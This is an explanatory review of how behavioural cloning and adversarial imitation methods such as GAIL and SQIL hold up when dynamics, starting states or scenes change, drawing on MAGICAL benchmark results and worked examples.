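# Robustness of imitation-learned policies to changed dynamics, noise and starting states

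## What do the imitation methods learn, and what can change afterwards?

Imitation learning trains an agent, usually a robot or a simulated body, from recorded demonstrations of a task instead of a hand-written measure of success. A person or a competent program performs the task repeatedly, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation), which the agent then follows without help. Behavioural cloning fits the policy directly to the recorded actions, and goes back to Dean Pomerleau's neural-network road vehicle of the late 1980s. Adversarial imitation, whose standard version dates from 2016, has the agent practise and adjusts its behaviour until a classifier can no longer distinguish it from the demonstrator's.

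Researchers have mostly tested imitation-learned policies in the environment where they recorded the demonstrations. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) argue in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* that such a test rewards precise reproduction and gives little information about any other setting. Outside a laboratory, the setting usually changes, for example when somebody moves the furniture, waxes the floor or fits a stronger motor. How well a policy still performs after such a change, and whether cloning or adversarial training loses less skill, depends first on what each method learned from the demonstrations.

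### A block, a corner and a decision process

In one task from the MAGICAL benchmark, a robot with a gripper must push a block across a flat workspace from one corner to the diagonally opposite corner. Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process. The state s includes the positions of the robot and the block and how the robot is moving, and the action a is a motor command. The dynamics T(s'|s,a) give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s', so they depend on friction and motor strength. The starting-state distribution p₀(s) gives the probability of each starting state. The reward r(s,a) is a number for each step, high when the block is in the far corner.

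A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the total reward it can expect, with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

V_π = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

In imitation learning the learner never receives r. It has only the demonstrations, and in some methods the chance to practise.

### What each method fits

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats the demonstrations as a heap of state-action pairs and trains the policy by supervised learning to make the recorded actions probable. The loss is

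L_BC = −E[ log π(a|s) ],

with the average taken over the recorded pairs. Neither T nor p₀ appears in it. A cloned block-pusher has learned which command went with which arrangement of robot and block, and the loss contains no term for where those commands lead.

Adversarial imitation compares visits as well as actions. Its central quantity is the occupancy measure, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define as

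ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π).

This is how often the policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. A policy that shoves the block along the diagonal has most of its occupancy on the diagonal. The measure also obeys a bookkeeping rule:

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a} T(s|s',a) ρ(s',a).

In words, visits to a state equal the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The right-hand side contains both p₀ and T. For a fixed p₀ and T, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, a result that Ho and Ermon rely on. If waxing the floor changes T, the same policy produces a different occupancy measure, and a different policy is needed to reproduce the old one, if any policy can.

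Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method that Ho and Ermon introduced, searches for a policy whose occupancy measure matches the expert's. It trains a policy π against a discriminator D, a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1:

min_π max_D  E_π[ log D(s,a) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s,a)) ] − λH(π).

In this convention D is high for the learner's pairs and low for the expert's; several later papers reverse it. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ sets its weight. Ho and Ermon used the entropy term on only one of their nine tasks. In each training iteration, the current policy runs in the environment, the discriminator takes a gradient step towards separating the new pairs from the expert's, and a reinforcement-learning step changes the policy to lower log D. Xu, Li and Yu, in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*,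 give the best possible discriminator as D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_expert). With this discriminator, the policy minimises, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a distance that is zero only when they are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still states GAIL in this form.

### What each method needs and what it leaves behind

BC needs only a dataset, while GAIL also needs an environment to train in. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Ho and Ermon ran GAIL for 500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 25 million pairs in all. The demonstrations consisted of 4 to 25 trajectories of about 50 pairs each, or at most about 1,250 pairs. The extra training made a large difference when there were few demonstrations. With 4 trajectories, BC scored 51 and GAIL 3,614, compared with 3,571 for the expert. With 25 trajectories, BC reached 3,384.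 On Reacher, a simulated arm, BC did better with 4 trajectories, scoring −11.0 against −67.2 for GAIL without the entropy term (higher is better). All of these scores were measured in the same environment in which the expert had performed.

BC produces only a policy, while GAIL also produces the discriminator that guided the policy's training. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that this discriminator is a poor reward for later use, because once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so it doesn't rank any action above another. For a similar reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the family of methods that infer a reward that would explain the demonstrations.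 Fu and colleagues' variant, AIRL, gives the discriminator a special form so that a reusable reward remains after training.

All of this assumes that the recordings include the expert's actions. A video of someone pushing a block does not. State-only imitation is imitation from recorded states or observations without those actions, and Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapt GAIL to it by feeding the discriminator pairs of successive states (s,s') in place of (s,a). The quantity to match becomes the state-transition occupancy measure:

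ρ_π(s,s') = Σ_a T(s'|s,a) π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π).

When demonstrations record only states, the learner must have the same effect on the world as the expert, whatever actions it takes, and several policies may achieve this. Cloning also has a state-only version. The learner first explores to fit a model of which action leads from one state to the next, then uses the model to guess the expert's missing actions, and finally clones those guesses.

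### What can change

Six kinds of change recur in the literature, and they act on different parts of the decision process.

| Change | In the block-pushing task | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The block begins a little further from the wall | The starting-state distribution p₀ |
| Scene | The block is blue instead of red, or there are more blocks | Formally p₀ as well; in practice the images that reach the policy |
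| Observation noise | The camera is grainy or a joint sensor drifts | The policy's input; the true state and T stay as they were |
| Motor noise | The wheels turn slightly more or less than commanded | The action that takes effect |
| Transition law | The floor is slippery or the motors are weak | T itself |
| Embodiment | A different robot, with other joints or another gripper | The available actions, often the description of the state, and T |

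The distinctions between these kinds of change are not always clear. In MAGICAL, a variant of a task consists of a distribution over starting states, a distribution over physical parameters and a time limit. A block's colour is part of the state, so changing it counts as a change of starting state, although for a policy that works from camera images it is mainly a perception problem. The benchmark gives the different changes separate names. "Jitter" moves the robot and all objects by up to 5 per cent of the possible range, "Layout" places them anywhere, "Colour" and "Shape" change those properties of the blocks, and "Dynamics" slightly varies friction and motor force without giving the policy the values.

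Motor noise overlaps with the transition law. If a command a comes out as some other action ã with probability N(ã|a), the policy faces new dynamics

T'(s'|s,a) = Σ_ã N(ã|a) T(s'|s,ã),

so every motor-noise experiment is also, strictly, a change of dynamics. What sets it apart is that the disturbance varies from step to step, whereas a slippery floor stays slippery for the whole run. Observation noise has no such translation. It leaves the physics alone and breaks the link between the true state and the policy's choice.

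Embodiment is the broadest of the six. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that one arm may be unable to make a motion that another can, and that several changes often occur at once, which makes it hard to identify what needs adapting. Some experiments labelled as changes of dynamics are mild changes of body. Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classes that kind of change as one in the agent's dynamics, as distinct from the environment's, and keeps the number of action dimensions fixed throughout. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "dynamics" to mean both the starting-state distribution and the transition law, while Fu and colleagues use it for the transition law, T, alone,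 which is more common.

One thing stays fixed in all six cases, namely the task. The block must still reach the far corner.

### Three tests that go by one name

A paper that reports "transfer" or "robustness to dynamics" may have run any of three experiments.

In a frozen-policy test, the experimenter changes the environment after training ends and runs the policy there with no further learning. Toyer and colleagues use this kind of test. They give each algorithm 10 trajectories from the demonstration variant and do all training in that variant, including GAIL's practice runs, before they run the policy in any test variant.

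Reward re-optimisation keeps a learned reward, discards the old policy, and trains a new one on that reward in the changed environment, using ordinary reinforcement learning. It uses no new demonstrations, but the new policy can train in the changed environment for as long as the experimenter allows.

In learning under mismatch, the change comes before training. The demonstrations come from one environment or body, and the imitator trains and is tested in a different one. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) studies this setting. *AMP* (2021), which trains simulated characters from motion clips, illustrates a difficulty specific to it. When the clips record a human actor, some transitions may be physically impossible for the character, so even a perfect learner could not match them exactly.

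These tests differ in how much experience the policy has had of the changed environment. A frozen policy has had none, while a re-optimised one may have trained there for millions of steps. An imitator under mismatch has also trained in the environment where it is tested, but with demonstrations recorded in a different one. Plain BC doesn't train by interacting with an environment, and it learns no reward that could be re-optimised. Its policy is always fitted to demonstrations from the original environment, so its score is in effect always a frozen-policy score. If a comparison lets the adversarial method train in the changed environment, the gap between it and BC therefore mostly measures the benefit of that extra training.

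Published tables mix policies carried over unchanged with policies retrained after the change. On the disabled ant, Fu and colleagues report −58.8 for a GAIL policy carried over unchanged, 130.3 for a policy newly trained on AIRL's reward, and 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. Only the last two policies were trained on the disabled ant, so the 189-point difference between GAIL and AIRL can't be attributed to the quality of the learned reward alone.

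Villin and colleagues also mix two kinds of test, and say so: their reward learners get a newly optimised policy for each test world, while BC uses a single policy everywhere. In small random decision processes, after 100 expert trajectories, the worst-case shortfall over 1,000 unseen dynamics (times 100, lower is better) was 20.0 for BC, 96.1 for GAIL and 13.6 for their own method when the training dynamics were diverse in an irregular way. By the paper's description, GAIL is among the methods whose reward is re-optimised, so the 96.1 apparently measures how well its leftover discriminator works as a reward. It is little evidence of how GAIL's own policy would have done if frozen, and so of whether BC withstands new dynamics far better than GAIL. Their method's lead over BC also needs careful interpretation, because their method could use demonstrations from ten different dynamics and BC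 had only one.

### Measuring the loss

Even within one protocol the ranking can turn on the yardstick. The plainest is the absolute score in the changed world. Retention is that score divided by the same method's score without the change. A third measure is the gap to an expert retrained in the changed world, and it allows for the possibility that the new world is simply harder. Villin and colleagues define their shortfall in this spirit, as the best achievable value under the new dynamics minus the value the learner's policy obtains there, both under the true reward. Take two invented methods, and suppose that an expert retrained in the changed world would score 0.60:

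| | Unchanged world | Changed world | Retention | Gap to retrained expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.54 | 60% | 0.06 |
| Method B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 90% | 0.15 |

Method A is the better choice for deployment because it scores higher in both the original and the changed environment, and comes close to the best score possible in the changed one. Method B retains a much larger share of its original score, but that score was lower to begin with. Retention is still useful for judging how well a laboratory score predicts performance after a change, and by that measure B is more predictable.

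Retention ratios need a scale with a sensible zero. If BC's score on Reacher fell from −11.0 to −22.0, the raw ratio would be 200 per cent even though the policy had got worse. Ho and Ermon plot their results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, and MAGICAL sets 0 at a robot that does nothing, which makes ratios easier to interpret. Ratios are still uninformative for a method that never learned the task, such as BC with 4 Hopper trajectories, which scores about 0.01 on Ho and Ermon's scale. For the disabled ant, where GAIL's score is below zero, the gap is the safer measure. It is 374 points for the frozen GAIL policy and 185 for the policy retrained on AIRL's reward, though only the retrained policy had practised with the disabled ant.

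## Why does a policy that matched its demonstrations fail when conditions change?

Demonstrations show the expert's actions only in the states the expert visited, so a policy can match every recorded action and still do almost anything elsewhere. Recording more runs in the same environment doesn't help if the expert never leaves those states. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that even unlimited data cannot determine the expert's actions in states the demonstrations never reach. Changed conditions cause many failures by putting the policy into such states.

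A cloned policy must still output an action in states the demonstrations never visited. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, the entries for unvisited states don't affect the BC loss. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) fills these entries with equal probabilities for all actions. A neural network instead extrapolates from the recorded states. The resulting actions may be good or bad, and the loss on the recorded pairs doesn't measure their quality.

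### Drift without any change in the environment

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the classical account of how a cloned policy reaches unfamiliar states even when the environment stays the same. Supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. A policy driving a car violates that assumption because each action influences the next state. Suppose a cloned driver steers slightly too far to the left. The next camera image is a little unlike any in the recordings, so the next action is less reliable, and the one after that starts from an even less familiar position. The harm depends on the task. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a mistake does little harm if the expert, taking over at that point, would return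 to its usual states within a few steps. Gao and colleagues (2026) still describe drift as a limitation of every variant of cloning they cover.

Xu and colleagues tested learners on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, giving each a single demonstration and varying the length of the task. The cloned policy fell further short of the expert as the task got longer, by 3 points over 100 steps, 571 over 500, 2,543 over 1,000 and 6,241 over 2,000. An adversarial learner stayed within about 35 points of the expert at every length.

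The adversarial learner encounters its own mistakes during training. DAgger, the algorithm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning*, provides this experience in another way: it runs the learner, has the expert label each state the learner reached with the right action, and adds these labels to the training data. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that adversarial imitation, which has no expert to query, needs a reward that also covers states missing from the data, and that the discriminator provides this reward in GAIL. In simulated control tasks, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) attributed most of inverse reinforcement learning's advantage over BC to the part of the objective that matches the expert's state visits.

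### A slippery lane

In Ross and Bagnell's account, the failure begins with the policy's own errors. A change in the dynamics can also start it, even if the policy copies the expert perfectly wherever the expert went. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) describes how both random disturbances and the policy's own errors push a cloned policy into states outside its training data, and how the two causes compound.

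A car can be at the lane centre, at the right-hand edge, or in the ditch beyond the edge. Once in the ditch, it stays there. On the training road, driving straight from the centre keeps the car at the centre. The expert drives straight on every step, so it never reaches the edge. At the edge, steering left returns the car to the centre in one step, and steering right puts it in the ditch.

The clone learns to drive straight ahead at the centre. It has no example for the edge, so we assume it guesses there and picks the correct action with probability q = 0.5.

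The adversarial learner starts with a poor policy, so it often leaves the centre in early practice runs. The discriminator learns to associate the edge and the ditch with the learner rather than the expert, and gives the learner a bad score in both. A car that steers into the ditch gets a bad score on every remaining step, while one that steers back will soon get good scores. The reinforcement-learning step therefore makes steering back more likely. Assume practice has raised q to 0.95.

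By the end of training, both policies keep the car at the centre all the time. The experimenter now freezes them and makes the road slippery, so that on each step from the centre the car slides to the edge with probability 0.1. Let x_n be the probability that a car starting at the centre is still out of the ditch after n steps. With probability 0.9 the car stays at the centre and has n − 1 steps to go. With probability 0.1 it slides to the edge, and from there the next action brings it back with probability q, leaving n − 2 steps to go. Hence

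x_n = 0.9 x_{n−1} + 0.1 q x_{n−2},  with x_0 = x_1 = 1.

x_1 is 1 because one step can take the car no further than the edge. For the clone, x_2 = 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 and x_3 = 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905. By 50 steps, the probability is about 9 per cent for the clone and about 80 per cent for the practised learner. Neither policy makes mistakes in the one state that the expert demonstrated, so the whole gap comes from their behaviour at the edge.

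Now suppose the test also reverses the steering at the edge, so that steering left leads into the ditch and steering right leads back. The practised learner still steers left 95 per cent of the time, so its q is 0.05. The clone still guesses correctly half the time.

| Test road | Clone, survival over 50 steps | Practised learner, survival over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100% | 100% |
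| Slippery | 9% | 80% |
| Slippery, steering reversed at the edge | 9% | 0.8% |

Practice helps when a disturbance moves the car into states where the old physics still applies, but it can hurt when the physics in those states has reversed. A full reversal is an extreme case. Weak motors or a waxed floor would more often make the practised action less effective without making it the worst choice, so some of the benefit of practice should remain.

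The clone's steady 9 per cent is not evidence that cloning is robust. Reversing the steering changes q to 1 − q, which leaves the clone's result unchanged only because its q is 0.5. If the demonstrations had included small corrections near the centre, a network might have extended them to the edge and achieved, say, q = 0.9. That clone would survive 64 per cent of the time on the slippery road and about 1 per cent with the steering reversed, much like the practised learner. The results in this example therefore depend on how well each policy happens to act at the edge, which a real comparison has to measure rather than assume.

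### The same policy has different visits under different dynamics

Because occupancy depends on the dynamics, a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure in training need not do so in a new environment. Write ρ_π^T for the occupancy measure of policy π under the training dynamics T, and ρ_E^T for the expert's. Perfect adversarial training achieves

ρ_π^T = ρ_E^T,

while the score in the changed environment depends on ρ_π^{T'}, the occupancy of the same policy under the new dynamics T'. The equality places no limit on how the policy acts in states that neither it nor the expert visits under T.

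In the lane example, the expert, the clone and the practised learner all spend all their time at the centre of the training road, so no discriminator could tell them apart. On the slippery road, with a discount factor of 0.99, the centre accounts for only 17 per cent of the clone's discounted visits and 63 per cent of the practised learner's. When the steering is also reversed, the practised learner's share drops to 10 per cent.

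The formula that Ho and Ermon use to recover a policy from its occupancy measure makes the gap visible:

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a'} ρ(s,a').

The probability that a policy takes an action in a state is how often it takes that action there divided by how often it visits the state. At the edge of the training road, both numbers are zero, so a policy could choose any action there and still match the demonstrations perfectly. An occupancy measure therefore determines a unique policy only in the states that the policy visits.

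No policy could restore the old occupancy after the change, either. A driver who recovered every time (q = 1) would never end up in the ditch, but about 9 per cent of their discounted visits would still be at the edge, where the expert had none. Ho and Ermon raise a related objection to exact matching that applies even when the dynamics stay the same. The demonstrations are a finite sample, so they leave out most state-action pairs in a large environment, and an exact match would forbid the learner all of those pairs merely because the sample was small. GAIL's objective instead penalises differences from the demonstrated occupancy smoothly.

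The adversarial objective does much better than cloning in states that are missing from the demonstrations but that the learner keeps reaching during practice. A two-step task from Xu and colleagues shows this. The task has two good states and an absorbing bad one. Each run starts in either good state with equal probability, but both available demonstrations start in the same one. In the other starting state, a tabular clone guesses between two actions, so it errs on the first step in a quarter of all runs and loses an average of 0.5 of the 2 points available. A learner that matches occupancy loses nothing. A wrong action in the undemonstrated starting state doesn't change the match at step one, but it sends the run to the bad state at step two, which the expert never visits. Reducing the mismatch at step two therefore corrects the action at step one.

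Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks in which only the expert's action keeps a run among the good states, assuming the learner knows the transition probabilities. The proof doesn't cover the last step of a run, because no later mismatch can correct an error there. They also tested a task with 20 states and runs of 1,000 steps, using one demonstration. The expert scored 1,000. BC fell 998.9 points short of that, and the adversarial learner fell 0.7 short. The gap is so large partly because the policies use a separate table for each step, so one demonstration covers only one of the 19 good states at each step. A network would fill in some of the others by extrapolation.

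The two-step task keeps starting half its runs in the undemonstrated state, however good the policy becomes. On the training road, though, a learner that drives well never reaches the lane's edge again, so the adversarial objective can no longer correct a bad action there.

### Recovery skill can fade late in training

This makes the assumed q = 0.95 doubtful for an adversarial learner that trains for a long time. In late practice runs the car hardly ever leaves the centre. Updates from those runs can still change what a neural network does at the edge, because it uses the same weights in all states. The training score won't show the damage. If q fell from 0.95 to 0.70, survival over 50 slippery steps would drop from 80 to about 25 per cent.

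*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) reports this kind of decline in ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a small maze and must go to the goal of that colour at the far end. The shortest routes to the two goals run along opposite sides of the maze. Once the agent has settled on these routes, it can tell the colour from its location and no longer needs to remember the signal. The test maze has a patch of ice that slides the agent from one route to the other.

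The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that trains only on runs of the current policy. Their score in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as they committed to fixed routes, because after a slide they could no longer choose the right goal. The same pattern appeared in two other grid worlds. In the maze, the agents gradually stopped using a remembered signal, which isn't quite the same as losing a steering skill. Suau and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to realistic tasks, and they didn't test imitation learners. But Ho and Ermon's version of GAIL also trains on runs of the current policy, so a similar decline is plausible.

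There is evidence that agents with larger bodies can score well but recover poorly, though it doesn't show that they learned to recover and then lost the skill. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, started each trained agent from the middle of a successful run by a different agent. The physics stayed the same, and the starting state was manageable, since the other agent had succeeded from it. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, PPO agents fell in 3.9 per cent of ordinary tests and in 81.6 per cent of tests that began from the states of other PPO agents. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards some randomness in the actions, fell in 0.9 and 38.0 per cent. Each agent had settled on its own running posture and often fell while trying to get back to it. On the four-legged Ant, failure rates never exceeded about 10 per cent, so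 the effect of an unfamiliar state depends a good deal on how easily the body falls over.

Lan and colleagues think SAC probably did better because its entropy term encourages exploration. GAIL's objective also has an entropy term, though Ho and Ermon mostly left it out.

Keeping unusual states in the training data can preserve a policy's ability to handle them. Suau and colleagues found that DQN, which learns from stored past experience, kept its score in the icy maze when it stored 100,000 experiences but lost some of it when it stored only the latest 10,000. PPO kept its score when a random action replaced the agent's own 20 per cent of the time, although this noise was not enough in one of the other grid worlds. Stored experience does not always prevent failure either. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that DQN agents trained on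 images can fail after small, plausible changes to their environment. Lan and colleagues instead restarted some of SAC's training runs from states the agent had visited earlier, favouring those where it now expected to do badly. On Humanoid, this reduced the failure rate when starting from other SAC agents' states from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent, without harming ordinary performance.

All these remedies give the learner more practice under the training physics, which is what it needs on the slippery road. But if the steering were reversed, a learner that had practised at the edge until q reached 0.99 would steer into the ditch 99 times out of 100.

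## Which method copes better with new starting positions and altered scenes?

GAIL's practice runs take place under the training conditions, so testing is needed to find out how much, if at all, they help in a changed scene. In the MAGICAL benchmark's tests of frozen policies, GAIL did somewhat better when objects had moved a little, and BC did better when colours had changed. Both mostly failed when everything in the workspace had been moved.

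### Eight tasks, each with one starting state

Toyer and colleagues built eight tasks in a flat simulated workspace. In the simplest, the robot drives into a coloured region. In five others, it pushes a block to the far corner, collects all the blocks of one colour, arranges blocks in a line, finds the duplicate of a given block, or removes the one block that doesn't match the colour of its region. In the last two, it sorts blocks into clusters by colour or by shape.

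Each task had 25 demonstrations, all from the same starting state, and each training run used 10 of them. The policy chose among 18 commands using the last four camera images, which covered about half a second. GAIL also had a million steps of practice in the demonstration scene. Each method trained five times per task with different random seeds, and each frozen policy then ran 100 times in every test variant. The table gives the mean scores over all tasks, with retention in brackets.

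| | Demonstration scene | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 (88%) | 0.14 (22%) | 0.39 (61%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 (96%) | 0.22 (31%) | 0.27 (38%) | 0.60 (83%) |

The Layout and Shape percentages need a small correction because each variant leaves out one task. Layout omits the corner task, where a random starting position would make the goal ambiguous. Both methods score almost perfectly on that task in the demonstration scene. On the seven tasks scored in both the demonstration scene and Layout, GAIL retains about a third of its score and BC about a quarter. Shape omits the driving task, which has no blocks, and with the same correction both methods retain 87 per cent.

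In the demonstration scene, the standard deviation is 0.29 for BC and 0.35 for GAIL, several times the difference between their means. Most of this variation comes from differences between tasks. BC, for example, scores 0.98 on the corner task and 0.16 on clustering by colour. Both methods used the same seeds and demonstrations, so comparing them task by task is more informative than comparing the pooled means.

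GAIL had a modest advantage over BC under jitter, retaining a larger share of its score in seven of the eight tasks. The exception was clustering by colour, which neither method had learned. When the robot had to find a duplicate block, GAIL's score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and BC's from 0.89 to 0.76. When it had to remove the mismatched block, GAIL's fell from 0.99 to 0.84 and BC's from 0.62 to 0.45.

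GAIL's advantage under new layouts is less impressive. Almost half of its total Layout score comes from the driving task, where it scored 0.71 and BC scored 0.48. The camera moves with the robot, and policies on this task tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forwards. This works from almost anywhere. GAIL's best Layout score on the other tasks was 0.32, for removing the mismatched block. Toyer and colleagues observed that the robot in that task drove much the same forward arc wherever it started.

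Changing the colours hurt GAIL more than BC. On the duplicate task, GAIL's score fell from 0.98 to 0.23, while BC's fell from 0.89 to 0.60. In the corner task, colour makes no difference to what the robot should do, yet GAIL dropped from 0.99 to 0.78 and BC from 0.98 to 0.96. When a colour was unfamiliar, the policies often froze or set off in the wrong direction. On several tasks, both methods did worse with new colours than with new shapes, which surprised Toyer and colleagues. Training randomly varied the image colours, but only rotated the hue by at most about 9 degrees, far too little to turn a red block blue.

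### How much is due to the adversarial objective?

The colour variation was one of several image augmentations, which are random changes to a picture that preserve its meaning. The others shifted the picture by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and added pixel noise. BC trained its policy on the altered images, but GAIL used them only to train the discriminator, because augmenting the policy's images made training unstable.

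Without augmentation, GAIL does worse than BC. In the demonstration scene, BC falls from 0.64 to 0.55 and GAIL from 0.72 to 0.44. Under jitter, BC falls from 0.56 to 0.37 and GAIL from 0.69 to 0.32. The adversarial objective alone therefore doesn't account for GAIL's better scores with augmentation. GAIL probably drops more because a discriminator with only ten demonstrations can recognise them by incidental details of the images, and its feedback is then a poor measure of how well the robot is doing the task.

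Without augmentation, GAIL still retained slightly more than BC under jitter, at 73 per cent against 67, but this is weak evidence because GAIL learned only two tasks properly in this condition. It retained 80 per cent on the driving task, where BC retained 94, and 65 per cent on the mismatched-block task, where BC retained 53.

The practice runs may still have contributed to GAIL's robustness. BC's policy trained on shifted and rotated images, with shifts about as large as the jitter in the test, while GAIL's policy never did. GAIL still handled jitter better when its discriminator worked. Augmentation seems necessary for GAIL's robustness here, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

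The camera mattered too. Toyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed view of the whole workspace, and the pooled scores of the two methods became almost identical:

| Fixed camera | Demonstration scene | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| GAIL | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The averages match partly by coincidence, because GAIL was perfect on the driving task in the demonstration scene, where BC scored 0.63, but failed completely at making lines and clusters. GAIL's weakness with colour clearly isn't inherent to adversarial training, since its Colour score on the driving task was 0.40 with the moving camera and 0.95 with the fixed one. However, switching from the moving to the fixed camera lowered its Layout score on that task from 0.71 to 0.08.

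The form of the adversarial objective also affects the result. A variant of GAIL that minimises the Wasserstein distance between occupancy measures scored 0.42 in the demonstration scene, 0.33 under jitter and 0.10 with new colours. BC did better in all three conditions.

Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, studied image processing further on ten tasks, three of them from MAGICAL. They added five kinds of representation learning, which trains part of the network on a side task such as predicting the next image. On average this improved on plain BC, but well-tuned augmentation alone helped as much. They also could not train GAIL reliably when the policy's images were augmented. So in image-based tests, a difference between BC and GAIL may come as much from how the images are processed as from the imitation objective.

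### Slightly different physics

In MAGICAL's Dynamics variant, where only friction and motor force differ slightly, the frozen policies scored as follows:

| Task | BC, demonstration scene | BC, Dynamics | GAIL, demonstration scene | GAIL, Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push block to corner | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Drive to region | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect one colour | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
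| Make a line | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Find the duplicate | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Remove mismatched block | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Cluster by colour | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Cluster by shape | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Both methods kept about 95 per cent of their average score. They differed clearly on only one task, finding the duplicate, where BC lost 0.12 and GAIL lost 0.02. BC's improvement at removing the mismatched block is probably chance, since its scores on that task varied a good deal between seeds. Changes this subtle don't show which method copes better.

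A last variant combines every change that a task allows. On the corner task, which allows new colours, shapes and physics but no new layout, BC scored 0.84 and GAIL 0.65. GAIL had scored 0.95 when only the shapes or only the physics changed, so the new colours are the most likely cause of its lower score. On the driving task the two methods scored about the same, at 0.28 and 0.29.

### Practising from the new start

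MAGICAL gives no method any practice from the changed starting positions. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) includes an experiment that allows such practice. Its method, soft Q imitation learning, replaces GAIL's discriminator with fixed rewards of 1 for demonstrated transitions and 0 for the learner's own. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains on equal shares of both kinds of transition.

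These rewards give the learner a reason to return to the demonstrated states. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the method's small bonus for random actions, a drive that stays on demonstrated transitions for ever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Getting back to such a drive after 20 unrewarded steps is worth 0.99²⁰ × 100, or about 82, while continuing into the grass is worth 0. Because turning back is worth more, the learner can discover how to do it by practice, even though no demonstration shows it.

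Reddy and colleagues tested a new starting position in Car Racing, a game in which the policy sees only images. The 20 demonstrations began with the car facing along the track. In the shifted condition, the car began at right angles to the track, and GAIL and SQIL practised only from that position. BC learned only from the demonstrations. The scores are average game rewards over three seeds.

| | Usual start | Sideways start |
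|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −68 | −21 |
| BC | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

When started sideways, the cloned car tended to drive straight ahead into the grass. The SQIL car made a tight turn, crossed some grass, got back on the road and then drove as the expert did. It scored 53 per cent of its score from the usual start, but the sideways start is harder for the expert too, and SQIL reached 78 per cent of the expert's score from there.

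GAIL never learned to drive. It did no better than random actions even from the usual start, so its −97 doesn't measure how well it copes with new starting positions. Reddy and colleagues attribute GAIL's failure to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images. Given the MAGICAL results, augmentation might have helped.

A second experiment, in Lunar Lander, is fairer to GAIL because the policy gets a short list of measurements instead of an image. The craft must land on a target. With 100 demonstrations and the usual starting position, BC and GAIL both succeeded 93 per cent of the time and SQIL 88 per cent. From a starting position absent from the demonstrations, BC succeeded 7 per cent of the time, GAIL 67 per cent and SQIL 89 per cent. Each figure comes from the method's best 100 consecutive episodes during training, which makes an unstable method look better than it is.

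Reddy and colleagues also ran SQIL with parts removed, which shows how much of this comes from practice. Without any practice data, it still succeeded 87 per cent of the time from the usual start, but only 12 per cent from the new one. That is close to the 7 per cent for BC, which also had no practice. With practice data from a policy that acted at random, SQIL reached 47 per cent from the new start. So the learner needed experience of the new situation, and especially of what its own actions led to there.

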